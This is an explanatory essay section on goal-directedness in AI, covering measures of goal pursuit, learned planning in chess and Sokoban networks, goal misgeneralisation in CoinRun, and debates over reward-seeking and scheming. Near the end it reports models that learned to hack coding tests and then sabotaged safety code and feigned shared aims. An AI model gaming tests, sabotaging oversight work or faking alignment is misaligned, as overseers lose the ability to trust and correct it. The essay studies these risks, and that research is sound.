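Choosing which goal to measure is a harder problem. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against its own text would reveal little. Researchers can also miss a goal that they don't think to test. The measure also covers only the conditions in which they observed the system. In the first section's maze with red doors, "reach a door" and "reach something red" would get the same score, and researchers would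 have to change the maze to separate them, much as they do in the causal test.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's choices can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, the system will look at least as directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. For example, a mouse that can get the cheese only by standing in one square will look at least as keen on the square as on the cheese. A high score therefore can't show which outcome a system seeks for its own sake.

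### Whether there is an objective fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that these scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. A goal can always be described in finer detail. They ask, for example, whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. They also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese and reacting to each other's moves. Each mouse's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become infeasible.

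They are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Their explanation is that very different weights can implement the same goal. This makes goals hard to identify from weights, but a classifier that fails on the weights might still succeed on the internal activity they produce.

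The objection is strongest against a claim that a system "has" some goal, with no further detail. Once researchers have specified the goal, the outcomes to measure and the environment, two of them should arrive at the same score, much as two people can agree on a car's speed relative to the road. Experiments can also settle some questions about detail. For example, replacing the cheese with other food would show whether the mouse wants cheese in particular. No experiment can rule out every finer description, so a useful report has to name the alternatives it tested.

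### Whether language models use their full ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the measure

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model averages 16.5 cm, and it would average 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness (GD) is its actual improvement over random choices divided by the improvement it is capable of, or 1.5/2 = 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

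Everitt and colleagues estimated the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities. They tested each part of a task separately, then simulated how the model would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it had separately. In the tower task, the model had to measure blocks with an instrument whose typical error was 10 per cent of a block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements is typically off by only 0.2 cm. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

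Most of the eight models did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly when that was its only job, but did no better than the others when it also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of using its full capabilities.

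A model with a low score may still be goal-directed. If its developers trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, it may be trading the assigned goal against another one. The measure also relies on the assumption that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. The tests took place in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

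### Looking for the goal inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an examination of its internal activity. In the tests, the model had to move one step at a time to a goal square on a map written as text. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

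With the door removed, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. On another map, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probes identified 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. About 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an imprecise internal map. Some of these moves could fit the reconstructed map by chance, however, because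 a probe's errors will sometimes make a wrong move look right. The true map correctly predicted about 87 per cent of all the model's moves, compared with about 83 per cent for the reconstructed map.

The mechanistic account also requires that the representation guide the model's choices, and there is little evidence that it does. In preliminary tests, the researchers edited the model's internal activity to represent the goal, or the model itself, at a different location. This changed the model's moves only when they edited every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. The map information is present in some form, but how the model uses it is not yet clear. The next section covers stronger evidence that trained networks plan internally.

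### Capability, autonomy, consciousness and interests

Goal-directedness is different from capability and from autonomy, though it is easy to confuse with both. Autonomy is how much a system does without instructions or approval. A coding agent that asks permission before every command has little autonomy but can be strongly goal-directed, while a thermostat can run unattended for years. Dias Ferreira uses "autonomous" differently, to describe an agent that is not acting on anyone's behalf under a mandate that person can revoke. By that definition, a game-playing agent in self-play is autonomous and a developer's coding agent is not, regardless of where their goals came from.

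None of the four accounts involves conscious experience. A chess engine fits most of them well, though few people think it feels anything. A daydreaming person is conscious without pursuing anything in particular.

A system has interests if things can go well or badly for it. Hamidi and Deacon describe a bacterium that regulates its water balance, temperature and acidity, which helps it survive and replicate. A fault in a thermostat is bad for the people in the room, but it is hard to see how it could be bad for the thermostat. Some people go further and claim that only evolved creatures have real goals (discussed in a later section).

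### Assigned and standing goals

An assigned goal comes from an instruction and ends with it, whereas a standing goal persists across tasks. A model that repairs a program on request has an assigned goal. If it also promoted the same product in every task, whatever the user wanted, that would suggest a standing goal.

A goal can also persist because the instruction behind it stays in force. Dias Ferreira describes a personal assistant that monitors its user's work, messages and health all day and decides when to interrupt. Its goals last across many tasks, but the user can end them by revoking the mandate, which they could not do with a goal that training had left in the weights.

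Everitt and colleagues measured only assigned goals. The model's behaviour with the useless key in the experiment by Arghal and colleagues may be evidence of a more persistent tendency. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction. But such an association is far from being a standing goal, and the experiment did not test whether the model would overcome obstacles to get a useless key.

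MEG could help to distinguish the two kinds of goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, for a system that follows instructions, researchers have to define the measured outcome relative to the instruction. Suppose that a robot is told to "fetch the cheese" in half of all trials and to "avoid the cheese" in the other half. If it always obeys, it reaches the cheese in half of all trials, so it scores 0 for the goal of reaching cheese and 0.69 for the goal of following instructions. A second robot always obeys "fetch" but obeys "avoid" only 60 per cent of the time. It reaches the cheese in 70 per cent of trials and follows instructions in 80 per cent, so it scores 0.08 and 0.19. The positive score for cheese is evidence of a preference that persists under opposite instructions. A habit of moving towards cheese would produce the same score, so researchers would also have to block the usual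 route and see whether the robot finds another.

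## Whether training produces planning and learned objectives

The chess engine and the lookup table in the previous section make the same moves, so ordinary games can't show which one a training process has produced. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that some kinds of training are more likely to produce the engine. They used the term mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, for a network that searches among options using an internal criterion. They expected such networks mainly in more advanced systems than existed then. Researchers have since looked inside several networks to see whether any plan.

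### Why training might favour search

Doing well at a task means ruling out many bad options. Hubinger and colleagues measure this in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Training can rule out options in advance by building heuristics into the weights, or it can produce a network that rules out some of them by searching when it runs.

Suppose that a task has N situations, each needing a completely different response, and that training can do P bits of work in total. A network that can do x bits of search costs f(x) bits to build. Training has to spread its remaining bits across all N situations, while the network can use its full search ability in each one. The total for each situation is

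(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 and it costs 400 bits to build a network that can do 20 bits of search, the totals are:

| Situations (N) | Habits only | Habits and search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 |

Search pays off above 20 situations because training builds it once and the network can use it everywhere.

Real situations usually have something in common, however. Braking when the car ahead brakes works on thousands of roads. If habits carry over like this, N in the formula is closer to the number of unrelated kinds of situation, which could be small even for a task that never repeats exactly. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model and point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

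The argument also relies on limited network size and on training's tendency to find simple solutions. A network of limited size can't store a separate response for every situation. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more room than a general method for solving mazes, so a strong enough bias towards short descriptions could produce a general maze-solver even if training used only one maze.

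But a very large network may have room for a great many habits. Extra size makes complicated search methods possible while reducing the need for them. Search is also simple only by some measures. A search method has a short description but takes many steps to run, so a penalty on running time favours working out the answers in advance. Evolution may have been under more pressure to compress than gradient training is, because it selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, while gradient training sets every weight directly.

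Even if search would get the best score, training has to reach it through small improvements. Part of a search algorithm may be useless on its own, which would leave training with nothing to build on, as happened to the Avida populations that were rewarded only for the hardest function.

Some of these considerations have changed since 2019. Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers then used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favours habits. They also expected search to be more likely in systems with memory, which can save intermediate results. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer and can use that text as memory. This weakens the objection about running time, although any search they do this way is at least partly visible in the text. Language models also learn from text written by people, who plan. Hubinger and colleagues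 suggest that a system able to model human planning could reuse the same machinery to do its own planning.

### What a capable agent has to know about its environment

A planner needs to predict what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to make such predictions. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

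The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The environment's rules never change, the agent sees the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then the window", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

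The proof infers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever works 70 per cent of the time. The researchers ask a robot to pull it 100 times, and the robot's first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the lever works at most k times or that it works more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. The researchers can estimate how often the lever works by finding the value of k where the robot's choice switches, without looking inside the robot.

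The error in the extracted probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101. For a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.005, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it is competent only at goals it can reach with its next action.

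They tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents always failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem covers only environments the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that restriction.

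The result is easy to overstate because it uses "contain" in a weak sense. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and researchers could extract a world model from it, even though the table does no planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

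A world model is also different from a goal. In the theorem, the goal is given to the agent and can change from one trial to the next, while the agent uses the same world model for every goal. The theorem therefore supports the claim that long and varied tasks select for knowledge of consequences, but it doesn't show that they select for a preference for particular consequences.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

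In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a separate search program, but the researchers studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the best line includes at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the follow-up.

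The main test was activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one input into its processing of another. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered board on which the original best move no longer worked well. They then copied the activity for one square at a time from the altered board into the network's run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

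They also found a single connection that often carries information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. Removing that connection, out of about 1.5 million like it, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the follow-up move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

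These interventions made the network's move choices worse in the cases where the look-ahead hypothesis predicts they would. They did not make the network plan towards a different follow-up, which would have been a stronger test. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz's later study of the same network, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found evidence that it considers more than one line and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

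*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on a set of "forgotten" puzzles and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move. The network is also limited as evidence about selection, because its developers trained it to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. It may have learned to look ahead because it was copying a system that did.

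### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The puzzle game Sokoban provides a cleaner test of whether training produces planning. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network for such games. It learns by reinforcement, without a built-in planner, a built-in model of the game, or examples of search to imitate. It has memory and performs several rounds of internal processing before each move.

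In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the DRC network's activity at each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes appeared to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

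To test whether the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table gives success rates in per cent.

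| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned pattern | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, learned pattern | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Here the researchers chose a new plan and the agent carried it out, which is stronger evidence of planning than an intervention that only makes a correct answer wrong. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became better predictors of its later actions. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the point in training when the plans appeared.

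Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan for a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a case as a success if the change worked for any alternative direction that did not obviously trap the box. When they imposed a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

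The agent also sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of these early circles. Its plans also improved faster while circling than at other times. It had apparently learned to delay until its plan was good enough, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

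#### Whether the agent searches

A plan is a sequence of future actions, but a learned optimiser must also search among alternatives. The evidence for such search is less clear. The 2024 study found no representation of each plan's value, so it concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with some of the same authors, reached a different conclusion. It found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store parts of planned routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. In 88.1 per cent of tests, the researchers made the agent take a different action of their choice by changing the movement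 channels directly.

The researchers could also partly explain how the network plans. Its weights extend a route one square at a time from the boxes and the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active, as their account predicts.

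Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that the network is an agentic learned optimiser, and they interpret the strength of the route signals as a learned measure of value. This measure differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step. The signals don't encode a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects the box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

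Whether this meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads it. The network builds competing routes and keeps one. But it tends to keep short routes because of how the routes grow, and the definition requires a criterion that the system explicitly represents.

The experiment matches most of the conditions in their argument. The network is small, with about 1.3 million weights, it has memory, and it trained on 900,000 different levels. A direct test of the argument would be to train networks on ten, a thousand and a million levels and check whether planning appears only with enough variety. The network's design may also have helped, because its internal grid matches the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a second game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

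### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, although its weights stay fixed. Some researchers have looked for learned optimisers in this ability, called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn in context by running a learning algorithm internally.

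The idea is easiest to see in linear regression. The prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the network has to predict y for a new x. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a weight of zero with step size η, gives this prediction after one step:

ŷ = η · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A simplified attention layer can compute the same sum. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ, uses the product to weight the matching yᵢ, and adds up the results. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new x is 3. With η = 0.2, both calculations give 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the correct answer for y = 2x.

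This shows that a network can carry out a step of optimisation without changing its weights. But the evidence is a match between two formulas, which is weaker than an intervention that changes behaviour as predicted. One could equally describe the calculation as a weighted sum of similar examples, with no search among alternatives. The calculation also describes some behaviour of full-sized language models poorly, because changing the order of the examples can change a model's answer but does not change the sum.

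Even if the description is right, the criterion the network optimizes is only prediction error on the examples in the prompt. In the 2025 Sokoban paper, Taufeeque and colleagues object that in-context regression is not agentic behaviour. The network isn't choosing actions to bring about an outcome in the world, and the next prompt replaces the examples that define its criterion.

### Planning ahead in language models

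A language model writes one token at a time, so a natural test of planning is whether it prepares for words it has not yet reached. In a rhyming couplet, for example, the second line has to end with a word that both rhymes and fits the rest of the line. A model could choose that word before starting the line, or look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

*ParaScopes* (2025) lists a study called "Planning in Poems" among the strongest evidence for planning in language models. In that study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates candidate rhymes before it starts the second line of a poem. When they suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line leading to a different rhyme, as expected if the model plans ahead.

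Other models seem to do this less often. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at the break between the lines, more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui changed the activity there, only Gemma-3-27B's choice of rhyme changed substantially. In the other models, the rhyme depended throughout on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect at the line break.

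By itself, a successful probe is weak evidence of planning. If the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "night", the second might well end in "light", so activity that encodes "night" also carries information about the future rhyme. The same caution applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), which reports that internal activity in a Llama model and a Qwen model predicts later tokens, and that the prediction gets much worse with distance. Its evidence for this is correlational.

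Agents built on language models also plan in writing, by listing steps and revising them when a tool returns an error. These plans can cover much longer tasks than writing a couplet. A written plan is easier to study than hidden activity, but a model can write a plan and then ignore it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the block-measuring test. Researchers therefore still need to change the plan and see whether the agent's actions change to match.

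### Planning for an assigned task and having a standing goal

The interventions on Leela and the Sokoban agent are good evidence of planning. Each network's aim comes from training and doesn't end when an instruction does, so it is not an assigned goal. But a standing goal must also persist across tasks, and we can't tell whether these aims would, because each network has had only one task.

Language models provide weaker evidence of a standing goal. When a model plans a rhyme, the plan serves the poem the user asked for and ends with the line. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal at all.

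A language model can have a hidden objective that persists across conversations. Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained one into a model in 2025 to test whether auditors could find it. Their experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such objectives.

To find a persistent goal that nobody designed into a model, researchers would need to identify a representation of some outcome that stays active across unrelated tasks and conflicting instructions. They would then need to show that changing this representation changes the model's plans in all of those tasks. The Sokoban experiments come closest to this method, but they cover only one game.

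## Whether learned goals match what was selected for

Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training receive the same reward, even if they would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. The maze with red doors in the first section was an imaginary example, but researchers have produced real ones in small game-playing networks. For language models, the main evidence concerns what else changes when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks.

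Goal misgeneralisation means that a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from incompetence, as when a robot falls over on unfamiliar ground. It also differs from reward hacking, where a system scores highly in a way its designers would not endorse. A system with a misgeneralised goal scores badly in the new conditions, which can happen even if the reward describes exactly what the designers want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a system can have both problems if the reward is flawed and the system then generalises badly from it.

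### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on a version with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which ended the level. A computer generated the levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few routes. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

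An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The researchers also tested their company's own method, in which an agent forms two hypotheses about what earned reward and a person picks the right one. After training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels.

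More varied training also helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the failure much less common. This gave the agent only a tiny incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55 per cent of the altered levels, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level, less than 1 per cent of the 10-point reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

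This remedy works if designers know what to vary. The original levels were already very diverse, but the coin's position did not vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the dangerous situation as a shift from training levels where the two goals almost never call for different behavior to later levels where they usually do. Some wrong goals are also harder to remove. In a maze game with cheese always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

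It is less clear what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. "Reach the wall" and "move right" both fit its behaviour, so the researchers tried a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept moving right. This is weak evidence of a goal, because a simple habit of moving right would produce the same result. The maze agent is a better example because it reached the corner in mazes it had never seen, each of which required a different route.

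In another experiment, an agent wrongly learned to pursue a useful step, collecting keys, as a goal in itself. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. None of these results shows that the agents search internally among options, and Langosco and colleagues point out that goals can misgeneralise without such search.

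### The analogy with human evolution

Human evolution is a popular example of the same mismatch. Sexual desire helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but contraception now lets people satisfy that desire without having children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, uses cases like this to argue that designers can't rely on gradient training to give a system the goals they intend.

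Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that evolution could shape people's values only indirectly, through how they learn and what they find rewarding, and that the values themselves formed during people's lives. Ancestral humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't reward them for caring about it. Gradient training, by contrast, acts directly on the weights behind a model's decisions, and human values already appear in a language model's training text.

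These differences make it hard to infer how AI systems will turn out from how humans did. But a system can have access to the right concept and still learn the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although shape and colour were both visible throughout training and nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape.

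Pope also draws a practical lesson from people's love of ice cream, another standard example. People who eat ice cream find it rewarding and learn to seek it out, which suggests to him that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. This advice is sensible, but it would not have prevented the failure in CoinRun, where the agent was rewarded only for collecting coins, as intended. The training lacked levels in which the agent could run to the end without earning a reward.

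Some published replies concern a different essay, Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which is about sudden jumps in capability. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the essay's claim that everything animals learn is lost when their generation dies. This dispute matters for explaining how quickly human abilities grew, but has little to do with goals. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects more generally that explaining one episode of evolution does not make all of evolution useless as evidence.

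That objection is correct but limited. A single example can refute the claim that selection for something always produces creatures that pursue it. It can't show how often learned goals differ from what was selected for in machine learning, where the training methods, the data and the designers' ability to run further tests are all different. CoinRun shows, without relying on the analogy, that such a difference can arise under a training method people actually use.

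### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. His argument covers policy-gradient methods, in which the policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. Each update strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action.

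Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the robot's ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. Later, the robot works out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for the robot to start pressing it, because no earlier update has strengthened thoughts about getting reward. If the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

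Theorems show that some reinforcement-learning methods find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that these theorems assume much more exploration than a real system could do. Without that exploration, a system may not learn to pursue the highest reward, just as a person who never tries cocaine does not become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

The more serious objection is that training favours whatever gets more reward, so it should favour systems that seek reward. Turner answers that if a robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, training favours binning rubbish as strongly as it favours seeking reward. He cites evolution as a case where selection for one thing did not produce creatures that pursue it. Pope, whom Turner credits with helping to inspire the essay, thinks evolution tells us almost nothing about how hard it is to give AI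 systems the right goals. The two views are compatible, because Turner needs evolution only as a counterexample to the general rule that selecting for something produces systems that pursue it.

Turner's argument shows that training on reward does not necessarily produce reward-seeking. It is weaker as a prediction about current language models, partly for a reason he gives. If a system trains on both mazes and sonnets, skill at mazes earns reward only in mazes, while thinking about what will earn reward could help with both. Turner also asks why an untrained system would think about reward at all, but he had not analysed systems that start from a pre-trained language model. Such a model's training text includes discussion of tests, graders and reinforcement learning. Pope's point about concepts therefore also makes reward-seeking more plausible, because the text that introduces a model to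 human values also introduces it to the idea of a score.

A system that seeks reward could be hard to distinguish from similar systems. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that pursue other things closely tied to success in training. For example, a system might seek the return on its current action rather than the reward for the whole episode. In typical cases it would behave like a reward-seeker, so researchers could not use ordinary training scores to tell the two apart.

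### Counting the goals that fit

One argument that training is likely to produce an unintended goal is that many goals fit the training data and only one is intended. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines a version of this argument about systems that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. According to this version, a huge variety of long-term goals would give a system a reason to do this, while far fewer goals would make it perform well for the reasons its designers intended. Carlsmith calls his preferred form of the argument "hazy" because it does not assume that every goal is equally likely.

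Nora Belrose and Pope replied in 2024 that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no rule for 1,024 possible inputs and trains on 900 of them. About 2 × 10³⁷ rules (2¹²⁴) match all the training examples, and only one also gives the right answer for all of the other 124 inputs. Yet trained networks often do well on examples they have not seen, because training reaches some rules far more easily than others.

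*Counting Arguments and AI* compares such reasoning to an old argument against evolution, that a protein is as unlikely to assemble itself as a tornado is to assemble a Boeing 747. That argument mistakenly treats evolution as pure chance and leaves out selection. The comparison doesn't quite fit the argument about goals, which counts only goals that have already passed selection. Belrose and Pope's example is a closer match, because all 2 × 10³⁷ rules fit the training data perfectly.

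Their reply defeats any argument that treats every goal as equally likely. Suppose that one intended goal and 99 others fit the data. If all 100 are equally likely, the intended goal has a 1 per cent chance. If training is 1,000 times as likely to reach the intended goal as any given alternative, the chance is 1,000/1,099, or 91 per cent. But if one of those alternatives is instead ten times as likely as the intended goal, the chance falls to 9 per cent. The number of goals alone is therefore not enough to calculate the chance, which also depends on how likely training is to reach each one.

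The CoinRun results support Belrose and Pope on this point but give little reassurance. Langosco and colleagues got the same wrong goals with several random seeds, so the goals were clearly not random. Training favoured a goal that was easier to learn than the intended one. The agent generalised very well to new levels with the coin in its usual place. Success on new examples of a familiar kind therefore can't show that a system has the intended goal, because a system with the wrong goal can succeed on them too.

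### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

The problem takes a different form in language models when a flawed test rewards them for cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on some of the company's real coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. The researchers first told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or by training it further on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the hacks worked. One hack ended the program before the tests could run, and another returned an object that counted as equal to any expected answer.

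The trained models cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share their developers' aims. When the researchers asked a model to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Training had not rewarded any of these behaviours. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues had described it earlier in 2025, after training models on insecure code.

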